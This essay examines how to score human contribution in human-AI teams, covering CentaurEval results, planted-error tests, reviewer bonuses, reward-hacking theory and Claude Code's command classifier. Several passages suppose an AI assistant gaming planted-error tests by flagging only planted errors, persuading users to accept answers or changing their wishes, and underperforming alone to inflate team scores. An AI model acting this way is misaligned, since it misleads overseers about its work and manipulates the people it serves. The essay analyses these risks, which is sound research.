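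A template entered the benchmark only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 versions and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 1 of 10. For 42 of the templates, none of the three models solved any version.

The main experiment used Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4. Forty-five participants each did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, and had an hour for each task.

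| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing technical faults such as a missing library | 2.89% |
| Human alone | 18.89% |
| Human with AI | 31.11% |

People solved 12 percentage points more of the tasks with the AI than without it (p = 0.007). The gain was larger on hard tasks (from 6.7 to 23.3 percent) than on easy ones (from 36.7 to 43.3 percent). Because people did better alone than the AI did alone, the gain counts as both augmentation and synergy. Under the swap test, a program that accepted everything would have solved under 1 percent of the tasks, so the people added about 30 points.

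In one session, the AI copied a slow method from an old script that the designers had included as a distraction. The participant told it to ignore the script and use a simpler strategy. The simpler strategy was still too slow, so the AI suggested rechecking only the parts of the problem that had changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do it. In some failed sessions, people had accepted the AI's misreading of the task.

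Luo and colleagues interpret the AI's near-zero score as a fundamental limit in its reasoning, but the score is weak evidence for that because they had selected templates that defeated these models. They also made the task descriptions wordier "to make it hard for LLM parsing". Without the extra wording, one of the easy tasks is just to count the numbers up to *n* that read the same forwards and backwards in binary. Part of the human's role here may therefore exist only because the designers obscured the instructions, although participants rated the tasks as realistic and real instructions are often confusing too.

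The participants were all East Asian students or recent graduates, aged 19 to 26, who regularly used coding assistants. Experienced professionals might do better alone, gain less from the AI, or both.

### When the AI starts to pass

The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration is "model-relative". Nobody appears to have published results for current models on CentaurEval. Coding models have improved so much since July 2025 that many of the templates would probably now fail the admission test.

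Sometimes better software around a model is enough to improve its performance. On Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard for a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after a switch to different agent software. The organizers also corrected some grading errors, then declared the benchmark solved.

Suppose a new model solves a share x of the CentaurEval tasks alone, and people working with it still solve 31 percent of the rest. The team score is then

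x + 0.31(1 − x).

When x rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the team's score rises from 0.66 to 0.93, but synergy falls from about 0.16 to 0.03. A person who approves everything would then score 0.90, so the benchmark would measure little beyond the AI's own performance.

Evaluators could replace the tasks that new models solve with harder ones. Approving the AI's work without reading it would then keep scoring near zero, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable. Developers would also still have a strong reason to improve the AI's solo performance, because under the formula each point the AI gains alone adds 0.69 points to the team score until evaluators notice and remove the tasks it now solves.

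### Scoring people on planted errors

In a planted-error test, the evaluator doesn't have to find tasks that the AI fails. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (ICO) suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their review is meaningful.

Counting only the errors people catch would reward someone who rejects everything. A better score subtracts the share of correct outputs they reject. In the notation of the acceptance model, this is

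(1 − β) − (1 − α) = α − β.

A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the planted errors and rejects 10 percent of the correct outputs scores 0.5. A reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero. The score measures discernment directly, and a more accurate AI doesn't automatically raise it. The score doesn't measure whether the reviewer can fix the errors she catches.

Planted errors can also give people a reason to keep checking. In the earlier checking example, checking an AI that is right 95 percent of the time cost the reviewer 3 but was worth only 1. Suppose the hospital now plants an error in one case in 20 and pays a bonus B for catching it. With the same 50 percent chance of noticing an error, a check is worth

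0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × B,

which exceeds 3 once B is above 82. Even with a perfect AI, a bonus just above 120 would be enough. Unlike pay for accuracy alone, this bonus doesn't have to keep growing as the AI's errors become rare, because the hospital decides how often errors appear.

### How often the errors should appear

Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns or explosives into the scans of some passengers' bags. Many countries require such systems, and airports also use them to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

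Screeners are also more likely to miss targets that are rare. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected a smaller share of the targets when 2 percent of the images contained one than when 50 percent did.

Planted targets can reduce this problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Ten percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and told the students afterwards where the T was. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms remained rare. A later experiment in the series suggests that the students improved because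 Ts seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

The extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10 to 25 percent. A hospital that planted errors this often would probably make its reviewers more careful, but only while it kept planting them. If it tested reviewers for a week and then stopped, the result would overstate how many errors they caught afterwards.

Planting very few errors makes the score unreliable. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 50 percent will usually score between 30 and 70 percent on a test with 20 planted errors, and between 40 and 60 percent on a test with 100. If the hospital plants one error in every 50 cases, a test with 100 errors requires 5,000 cases.

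### What people look for when they expect a test

People who are shown planted errors of one kind may learn to look only for that kind. When Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students search for both Ts and Os, the students got better at detecting each letter the more often the planted displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling the commonly planted letter, but didn't inspect more shapes overall. A hospital that planted only wrong dosages might therefore improve the checking of dosages but not of diagnoses.

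The errors also need to be hard enough to spot. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily identified faulty code when it failed a visible check, but when defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and remained confident. A test containing only errors that fail a visible check would make these reviewers look much more careful than they were.

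*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models caught them at once. To make good errors, the designers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. Omissions would probably test people well too, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

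For scientific work, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing a single known change. It also recommends comparing an ordinary request with an explicit instruction to audit the work. The difference would help evaluators tell whether people can't find an error or just aren't looking for one. Only an unannounced test, like the one in which 13.6 percent of Claude Code testers blocked a dangerous command, measures how people behave when they don't expect an error.

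### An assistant that flags only the planted errors

Training an assistant to raise people's scores on tests with planted errors could produce one that helps them pass the test but not find real mistakes. The assistant can't identify most of its own mistakes, but the evaluator inserts the planted error after the assistant has answered. If the assistant can see the screen, it can find the planted error by comparing the displayed answer with its own.

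Suppose a set of cases contains ten planted errors and ten that the AI made itself. The AI warns the doctor about every planted error, and she finds two of the AI's errors on her own. She catches 100 percent of the planted errors but only 20 percent of the real ones. Optimizing for the score can produce this result without anyone intending it, because warnings about planted errors raise the score and warnings about correct answers lower it.

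Planted errors may also be easier for people to spot than the errors a trained AI still makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when developers train an AI on human feedback, its remaining errors will resemble those people don't notice. An evaluator who invents plausible mistakes may produce mostly ones that people would catch.

Mistakes that the same AI made on old cases with confirmed answers would be more realistic, as long as evaluators kept them secret from the developer. The AI also couldn't detect them by comparing them with its own answers. But such mistakes become scarce as the AI improves, and evaluators would need a new set for each model. In live work, the hospital would have to correct every planted error before it reached a patient.

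### Facts and preferences that only the person has

Evaluators can also give the person information that they withhold from the AI. If the answer depends on something a patient said in the consulting room, even a very capable model can only guess without it. A person who just approves that guess adds nothing, so the team does well only if the person contributes the information.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark of 240 tasks. In some, a teammate holds the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realize it matters. A task counts only if the model can solve it alone when it has all the facts, so a failure probably reflects poor teamwork. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 percent of these tests, while models that anyone can download averaged 30 percent. In another set,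 where a teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws, the leading models passed only 45 percent.

Such tests reward an AI for asking good questions, but in this benchmark one teammate followed a fixed script and the others were language models. The leading models' high pass rate shows that a task can require information from a teammate without requiring that teammate to be human.

A stricter version of the swap test would therefore replace the person with a program that has the same facts and supplies them when asked. If the score stays the same, the person was only a data source. For example, if a doctor's contribution is typing in lab results, the hospital could replace it by connecting the AI to the laboratory's computer.

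The human has a larger role if she has to recognize what matters. For example, she might notice that a patient hesitates when asked about alcohol, and mention it even though the AI had no reason to ask. Evaluators need real participants to test this, because simulated patients did much better than real people in the study by Bean and colleagues.

Preferences are harder to move into a database because people often form them while they work. The woman writing her father's eulogy may see a draft and only then decide that it is too solemn. If evaluators give each participant a card with assigned preferences, such as "short, with no jokes", an outsider can check the result, but the participant only relays them. Participants who use their own preferences have a real role, but they are also the best judges of the result, which makes the scoring circular again. Assigned preferences can still be used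 to check responsiveness, because evaluators can change the card and see whether the text changes to match.

### Paying people to think for themselves

A person who has something to add may still not bother. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary pay encourages this. They build on the model of Bansal and colleagues, in which it pays to accept the AI's answer once its confidence reaches a threshold. With h for the person's chance of being right alone, λ for the cost of the effort and S for the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer, the threshold is

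h − λ/S.

So a person may sensibly follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. A bonus θ for correct answers that people work out themselves changes the threshold to

h + (θh − λ)/S.

The bias disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/h, where λ is the value of the person's effort in pence and h is how often they are right. If someone is right 80 percent of the time and their effort is worth 2 pence to them, the bonus should be 2.5 pence.

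Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves on another screen. Of the three groups, one received the same bonus on every image, and another received a larger bonus only where the AI was unsure. Maximum earnings were the same in all three.

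| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for choosing it oneself | None | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
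| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance. But when every image carried a bonus, many people seem to have entered the AI's label themselves just to collect the money, and some said they did. The 45 percent figure overstates this, because people who label more images themselves will also honestly agree with the AI more often.

There is only weak evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy. The overall gain was 0.09 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce with 60 people per group, even though Holstein and colleagues' weighted tests give p < 0.001. The gain was larger on images where people usually beat the AI, at 0.25 standard deviations, but chance could plausibly explain that too.

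People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image. A team score that counted correct answers would therefore have been highest with the bonus on every image, which encouraged the most copying.

The bonuses made people less likely to accept the AI's answer directly, but didn't clearly make them better at judging when to accept it. On images where the AI usually did better, direct acceptance fell from 73 percent to 52 percent with the targeted bonus and to 30 percent with the other. Accuracy on those images didn't fall, perhaps because many people gave the AI's answer anyway.

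### Answering before the AI does

The participants could copy the AI because they saw its label first. An evaluator can prevent this by making people commit to an answer before the AI's appears. This also provides a human-alone score for the same cases, and a record of every change:

final score − first score = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled,

with each term as a share of all cases. Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 cases right at first and 88 after seeing the AI's advice. She might have corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 7. The second pattern suggests that the AI sometimes talks her out of good judgments, which the team score alone wouldn't reveal.

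The evidence that deciding first improves decisions is weak. Deciding first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, and the data analysts abandoned most of their early preferences when the agent disagreed. Holstein and colleagues cite a study that found less brain activity in people who used AI immediately than in people who first worked alone, but that doesn't show which group made better decisions. Deciding first may still help people keep their ability to work without AI.

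A person in a hurry can enter any answer to unlock the AI's. An evaluator could detect this by comparing the accuracy of first answers with the same person's accuracy on cases where no AI is available. A hospital could also pay the bonus for correct first answers, since nobody can copy an answer they haven't seen. Holstein and colleagues didn't test this combination. To save time, people could decide first on only a random sample of cases.

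### Four conditions and a test without AI

Kulveit and colleagues propose a software benchmark that would combine several of these checks. It would compare people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team. It would also test participants without AI before and after the session, using a separate set of problems. Evaluators would also record the time taken and the quality of the code. The benchmark has no results yet.

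The people working alone provide a baseline for learning as well as for augmentation. Suppose their unaided score rises from 60 to 68 over the session, while the unaided score of people who used the AI stays at 60. The AI users' own scores show no loss, but they missed 8 points of improvement.

| Failure | Sign in the results | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Unread approval | The team does no better than the AI alone, and people accept most wrong suggestions | Too few wrong suggestions to count |
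| Persuasion | People accept more wrong suggestions from a new version of the AI | Choices with no single right answer |
| Tuning for satisfaction | Users' ratings rise but the number of problems solved doesn't | A score that averages the two |
| Loss of unaided skill | People with the AI improve less than people without it | A decline that takes months |

Automatic tests and outside code reviewers would also avoid most circular scoring. But the design wouldn't reveal an AI that held back when working alone.

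Recording how people and AI work together seems worth the effort. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use the command line, found that models with similar task success could differ in how well they collaborated.

Such experiments are difficult to run, however. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers experienced in measuring how much AI helps people. The interviewees described models that changed during a study, participants who could easily use AI when they weren't supposed to, and large differences in people's skill with AI. Suggested remedies include using a fixed version of the model and training participants until their skills are similar.

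One of the researchers also distinguished how well people use an AI now from how well they might use it after a few years of practice. If a team does no better than the AI alone, the participants may not have learned yet where the AI goes wrong. Following them for several months would help show whether this is the reason and might reveal a gradual loss of skill, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

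## Whether any team score can reliably reward human contribution

The failures described so far have different causes, but a short skeptical argument suggests that some failure of this kind will always be possible:

1. A team score depends only on the finished work.
2. A sufficiently capable AI can produce the same finished work with a passive human.
3. So nobody can tell from the score whether the human contributed.

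A team score can't reliably reward human contribution if it depends only on the team's results and the same results can come from different amounts of human contribution. For example, a hospital team that gets 94 of 100 diagnoses right scores 0.94 whether the doctor corrected four of the AI's mistakes or a better AI made four fewer mistakes and she approved all its diagnoses.

If asking the doctor a question is the easiest way to gain a point, a developer who wants a higher score will have the AI ask, so the argument doesn't show that developers will make people passive. But the score gives the developer no reason to keep having the AI ask once a better model can gain the same point more easily without asking.

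### Scores that look beyond the finished work

Premise 1 is false for some scores. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports how many actions the simulated human took and how evenly the teammates shared the initiative, as well as the quality of the result. A developer could also reward the AI's conduct directly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish objectives based on outcomes from objectives based on actions, such as imitating what people do. A hospital's AI could learn to imitate a good junior colleague, who asks before making a choice that belongs to the doctor. But imitation can't reward a better method that no person has thought of.

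Counting human actions is a weaker reply to the skeptic than it seems, because the AI can inflate the count. If it gives the doctor ten buttons to press, the log will contain ten human actions. The skeptic can therefore widen premise 1 to cover any record of a single session, and claim that a capable AI can produce the same record with a human who adds nothing.

The widened premise still fails for scores that compare sessions. Whether a person contributed depends on what would have happened if she had been absent or had given different reasons, and a record of one session doesn't contain that. An evaluator can find out with the swap test, or by changing the person's instructions and rerunning the task. These comparisons require extra runs, and developers can game several of the resulting scores by making the AI do worse alone. But they show that some scores can distinguish a contributing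 human from a passive one.

### When the person's own aims define success

Premise 2 is false for tasks that the AI can't yet do, which included the CentaurEval problems when their designers chose them, but that exception disappears as models improve. Work that succeeds only if it serves the person's own aims may be a more lasting exception. However capable an AI is, it can't write the eulogy a woman wants for her father unless it can find out what she wants.

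An AI that had read years of a user's letters could perhaps predict most of her wishes without asking, so she could be passive and still get the text she wanted. This is less clearly a failure, since different wishes would have led to a different text. She may form other wishes only when she sees a draft, and she has to take part then because the AI had no existing wishes to predict.

But if her wishes are still forming, the AI can influence them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the general problem, which researchers call *performativity*. A system can change the people whose responses it learns from, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The target then changes as the system learns.

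Suppose a draft meets a share f of the woman's wishes, and the AI talks her out of a share u of the others. If she starts from full marks and takes off marks only for unmet wishes that she still has, the score is

f + (1 − f)u.

Suppose the draft meets 60% of her wishes (f = 0.6) and the AI talks her out of 70% of the rest (u = 0.7). The score is then 0.88. Raising f by one percentage point adds 0.003 to the score, while raising u by one percentage point adds 0.004. Persuasion raises the score more than meeting her wishes does whenever u is larger than f. If u reaches 1, every draft gets the maximum score and premise 2 is true again.

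Grading the text against notes she made beforehand keeps the standard fixed, but a capable AI can then satisfy the notes without her, and anything she discovers while writing no longer counts. Leaving her aims open would let the AI shape them. The notes are still a contribution, and some people would want to make no other. So premise 2 is too strong for this kind of work, because the AI needs something from her, although a developer can reduce how much it needs.

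### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined a more general version of the problem. They asked when a developer can optimize a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true goal, without any risk of making things worse. In their setting an AI follows a *policy*, a rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ that it ranks in the wrong order:

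J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′),

where J is the expected total reward. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is really better, but it never reverses their order.

In an invented example, a hospital can buy an AI assistant in one of three styles. "True value" means what the hospital would want if it could measure everything, including the doctor's contribution.

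| Style | Team score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the doctor what the patient told her | 94 | 10 |
| Gives an answer and leaves her to check it | 90 | 6 |
| Persuades her to accept every answer | 90 | 0 |

The team score is unhackable for these three styles. It is the same for the last two, although their true values differ, but it never ranks a worse style above a better one. Suppose a developer can also mix the styles. An assistant that asks in half of the cases and persuades in the other half has a team score of 92 and a true value of 5. The team score is then hackable, because this assistant has a higher team score than the one that leaves the doctor to check, but a lower true value.

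Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies contain an *open set*, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Containing an open set roughly means that the developer can adjust the AI's action probabilities slightly in every direction.

The team score can rank policies in the wrong order even when we consider only those close to the best possible. An assistant that asks in 98 percent of cases and persuades in 2 percent has a team score of 93.92 and a true value of 9.80. One that asks in 97 percent and leaves the doctor to check in 3 percent has a lower team score, 93.88, but a higher true value, 9.88. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies, which almost always take the same action in a given situation.

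The exception is a finite set of policies, such as a list of finished products. Every true reward then has some informative proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank everything as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies differ in more than one way. With only two products, any score that separates them puts them in either the right order or the wrong one.

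The theorems support different conclusions about using a team score to choose an assistant and using one to train it. For a hospital picking from a short list of assistants, the theorem guarantees that an unhackable team score exists, but not that the hospital is using it. A developer training a language model can adjust its probabilities almost continuously, so any informative team score that ranks policies differently from the true goal is hackable. Adding components to the score doesn't change this unless the total ranks policies the same way the true goal does.

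The result doesn't imply that training on a team score will do harm. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking." The policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order may differ by a trivial amount, or training may never reach them. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as an excellent policy that has a low proxy score and that no developer would find. The theorem applies equally to AI-only benchmarks, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

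The proofs also assume finitely many situations, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. They treat the doctor as a part of the environment that reacts in a fixed way, so they don't cover a doctor who grows lazier or loses skill unless the description of the situation includes those changes. They also don't cover errors that arise when a developer trains with simulated doctors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses this kind of error. It proves that when the set of policies is large, a wrong model of the environment almost always reverses some rankings of policies, even if the score is perfect. A small set of policies doesn't guarantee that the rankings will be correct either.

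### How far optimization can safely go

Even if no realistic team score is safe under unlimited optimization, a developer might still gain from optimizing one a little. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a simple method in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising n increases how strongly the method optimizes for the reward model's score.

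Suppose a reward model predicts how readily the doctor will approve each draft. Usefulness rises with predicted approval, from 0 for the lowest-ranked draft to 0.98 at the 98th percentile, but the drafts in the top 2 percent are persuasive and useless.

| Drafts to choose from | Average percentile of the chosen draft | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 88 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 94 | 0.67 |
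| 64 | 98 | 0.26 |

Choosing among 7 drafts helps a good deal, but choosing among 64 is worse than not choosing at all, because the chosen draft is usually one of the useless ones.

Khalaf and colleagues find four possible patterns for true quality under optimization: it can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of harmless error, in which the proxy is always too high by the same amount, so the best answer still scores highest. An imperfect team score becomes dangerous if its errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring behaviors.

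In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ, and ask what happens to G as someone selects for ever higher values of M. They build on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, in which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) called the law weak when further optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

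If goal and error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, selection keeps helping. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

m·(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the measure brings about 0.8 points of the goal. Among the top scorers the measure and the goal become almost uncorrelated, but the goal still rises, and so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

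They also analyze a case in which extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal toward its minimum. In one version, doubling the score threshold for selection cuts the goal's expected value to about a quarter of what it was.

For a team score, the benign case would be that assistants differ mainly in how well they use the doctor's input, and nothing else affects the score much. The harmful case would be that a trick occasionally adds a great many points without that input. The comparison is loose because both results describe scores with no upper limit, while a team can't get more than 100 percent of diagnoses right.

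A developer who wants to stop in time has to find the turning point. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding it, but the method requires measuring true quality on a sample of answers. An evaluator of human-AI teams could get similar measurements by replacing the doctor, or changing what she knows, in a few hundred cases after each round of training. That would be too much work for a training signal but perhaps manageable for deciding when to stop.

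Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find the turning point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal in full. They want a fixed limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. Their argument seems weaker for a single hospital task, where evaluators can check for a decline after each round and return to an earlier version. It is stronger for losses that take years to appear, such as fading skill.

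Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some proxy, optimized to some limited degree, does better than acting with no information, however little information a designer can give about the true goal. This supports mild optimization in general, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether its team score is such a proxy or how much optimization is right.

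### Why a weaker incentive can work better

Economists reached a similar conclusion about pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that if an employer pays well for the task that is easy to measure, workers neglect the others. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better with weak incentives or none.

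The model of benchmarking by Haupt and colleagues is an adaptation of this one. Its general version allows one kind of work to make another more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. Suppose a lab can put effort a into raising the team score and effort h into drawing on what the doctor knows, each unit of effort adds one point, and the total cost is

½a² + ½h² + k·a·h.

The larger k is, the more the two compete. A point on the team score is worth w₁ to society and a point of human contribution is worth w₂. Evaluators measure the team score almost exactly, but contribution only with noise s, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. Their general formula then gives these best weights:

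weight on contribution = w₂ / (1 + rs)

weight on team score = w₁ − k·w₂·rs / (1 + rs).

The table uses k = 0.5, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.

| Noise in measuring contribution (rs) | Weight on contribution | Weight on team score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Too noisy to use | 0 | 0 |

Although the noise affects only the measure of contribution, the best weight on the team score also falls. The last row corresponds to the fixed wage, since the evaluator should give no weight to even a perfectly accurate team score. Any reward for that score would pull the lab away from something more valuable.

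This result holds only if the two kinds of work compete, which k measures. If k is zero, the team score keeps its full weight of 1. If k is negative, because work on better questions also improves accuracy, the team score should have a weight above 1. Nobody seems to have measured k for an AI lab.

The fixed-wage argument is also hard to apply here because an employer controls most of a worker's pay, while the designer of a team benchmark controls only one of the rewards a lab responds to. Customers and AI-only benchmarks already reward labs for accuracy. Withdrawing the team score would leave those incentives in place, so labs might not shift any effort back to supporting the doctor.

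Haupt and colleagues have applied their model only to existing AI-only tests, using a survey of what 1,500 workers wanted from AI. When they linked test questions to work activities, only about 6 percent of the links were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI help. Between 27 and 29 percent were to activities where workers wanted little or no AI. The researchers estimated costs and noise from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and counted only workers' interests. Still, their results suggest that current benchmarks reward labs for things many workers don't want, which is a reason to hesitate before abandoning team scores.

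### Using many measures at once

One response to the skeptical argument is to keep scoring but make the score harder to satisfy by accident. Kulveit and colleagues propose thirteen metrics, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures of the same goal could weaken Goodhart's law because their errors partly cancel. A trick that raises one measure may lower another. For example, an assistant that persuades the doctor to accept everything scores higher on accuracy but lower on a test of whether the doctor catches planted errors.

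The main weakness of combining metrics is that they share errors. If a quarter of the error variance is common to all thirteen metrics, their average still has 31 percent of the error variance of a single metric, and even averaging a thousand would leave 25 percent. For example, successful persuasion could raise accuracy, satisfaction and the user's sense of control together. A fixed weighted sum is still a single score, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it.

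Evaluators can do somewhat better by setting a minimum for each measure instead of adding the measures up. A developer then can't offset a doctor's failure to catch planted errors by pleasing her more. But the developer can still optimize anything above the minimums, and someone has to decide what the minimums are.

### Diagnosing with team scores but never training on them

Evaluators could instead use team scores only to diagnose problems. This keeps optimization weak and the number of candidates small, which is when a score is most likely to stay informative. It also suits expensive tests with real people, which would be hard to run thousands of times in training.

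Outside evaluators can help by keeping the test secret. When Anthropic was improving the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, Apollo Research, a safety company, showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After the changes, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to attacks it had never seen, so the improvement was probably real. An evaluator could withhold team tasks in the same way.

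A rule against training on the team score is hard to enforce, because a lab that keeps its best-scoring releases is in effect training on the score slowly. A rule strict enough to prevent that would also remove the main reason for team scores, which is to influence what developers build, because a private diagnosis that no lab competes on won't do that. Using the score only for diagnosis therefore suits a hospital assessing its own teams much better than a field trying to change what developers build.

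### Moving people from approvals to plans and limits

The human's role can also change. Since August 2026, a classifier has reviewed individual commands in Claude Code by default for most subscribers, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. People still decide what they want done, and they can reject a plan or add rules for actions the classifier must never allow. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user.

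The case for rewarding people's influence on plans is that they seem to contribute more when a question concerns their aims. Claude Code users, for example, rejected plans far more often than single commands. Changing a plan also affects everything that follows from it, and an evaluator can test that influence by altering the plan and checking whether the result changes to match.

However, many people set limits that restrict very little. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule for commands that needed no approval. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing. The new mode ignores rules that broad, which is probably safer, but then the company's classifier determines what is allowed, rather than the user's limit.

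Users may also accept a plan because it is persuasive. The plans that users rejected so often were not, as far as anyone has reported, optimized for approval. If a developer began to reward plans that users accept, the rejection rate could fall because the plans had improved or because they had become more persuasive, like the one-sided advice that analysts adopted from the agent in the trial. Anthropic's evidence also concerns safety and output. Its business customers who used the new mode completed about 25 percent more code changes, but that figure doesn't show whose judgment shaped the changes.

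### Securing human roles by rule

A hospital, a profession or a legislature can decide that certain choices belong to a person, whatever the team score. A rule could require a doctor and patient to agree on the aims of treatment before an AI proposes one. Nobody would then have to prove that the patient's involvement raises accuracy, and a developer couldn't remove that involvement by building a better model. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat job design and the allocation of authority as part of the same problem as pay, which is good precedent for using both where measures fail.

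Rules that reserve a decision for a person work best when that person should decide for reasons other than accuracy. A patient's right to refuse surgery doesn't depend on how well patients predict its results. The case for such rules is much weaker for technical checks. If the AI is more accurate without the doctor, a rule that gives her the final decision causes some patients to be misdiagnosed, and if she approves everything, the rule only makes her the person to blame.

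The main weakness of a rule requiring human involvement is that people can comply without thinking. Claude Code required users to approve its actions, and they approved nearly all the requests or switched them off. An inspector therefore still has to measure whether people contribute, for instance by changing a patient's stated aims in a test case and checking whether the treatment plan changes. That measurement is easier to keep reliable than a leaderboard, because it only has to detect roles in which people no longer contribute, and no developer gains by scoring a little higher. But a hospital that wanted to pass at the lowest cost could still coach its doctors for the inspection.
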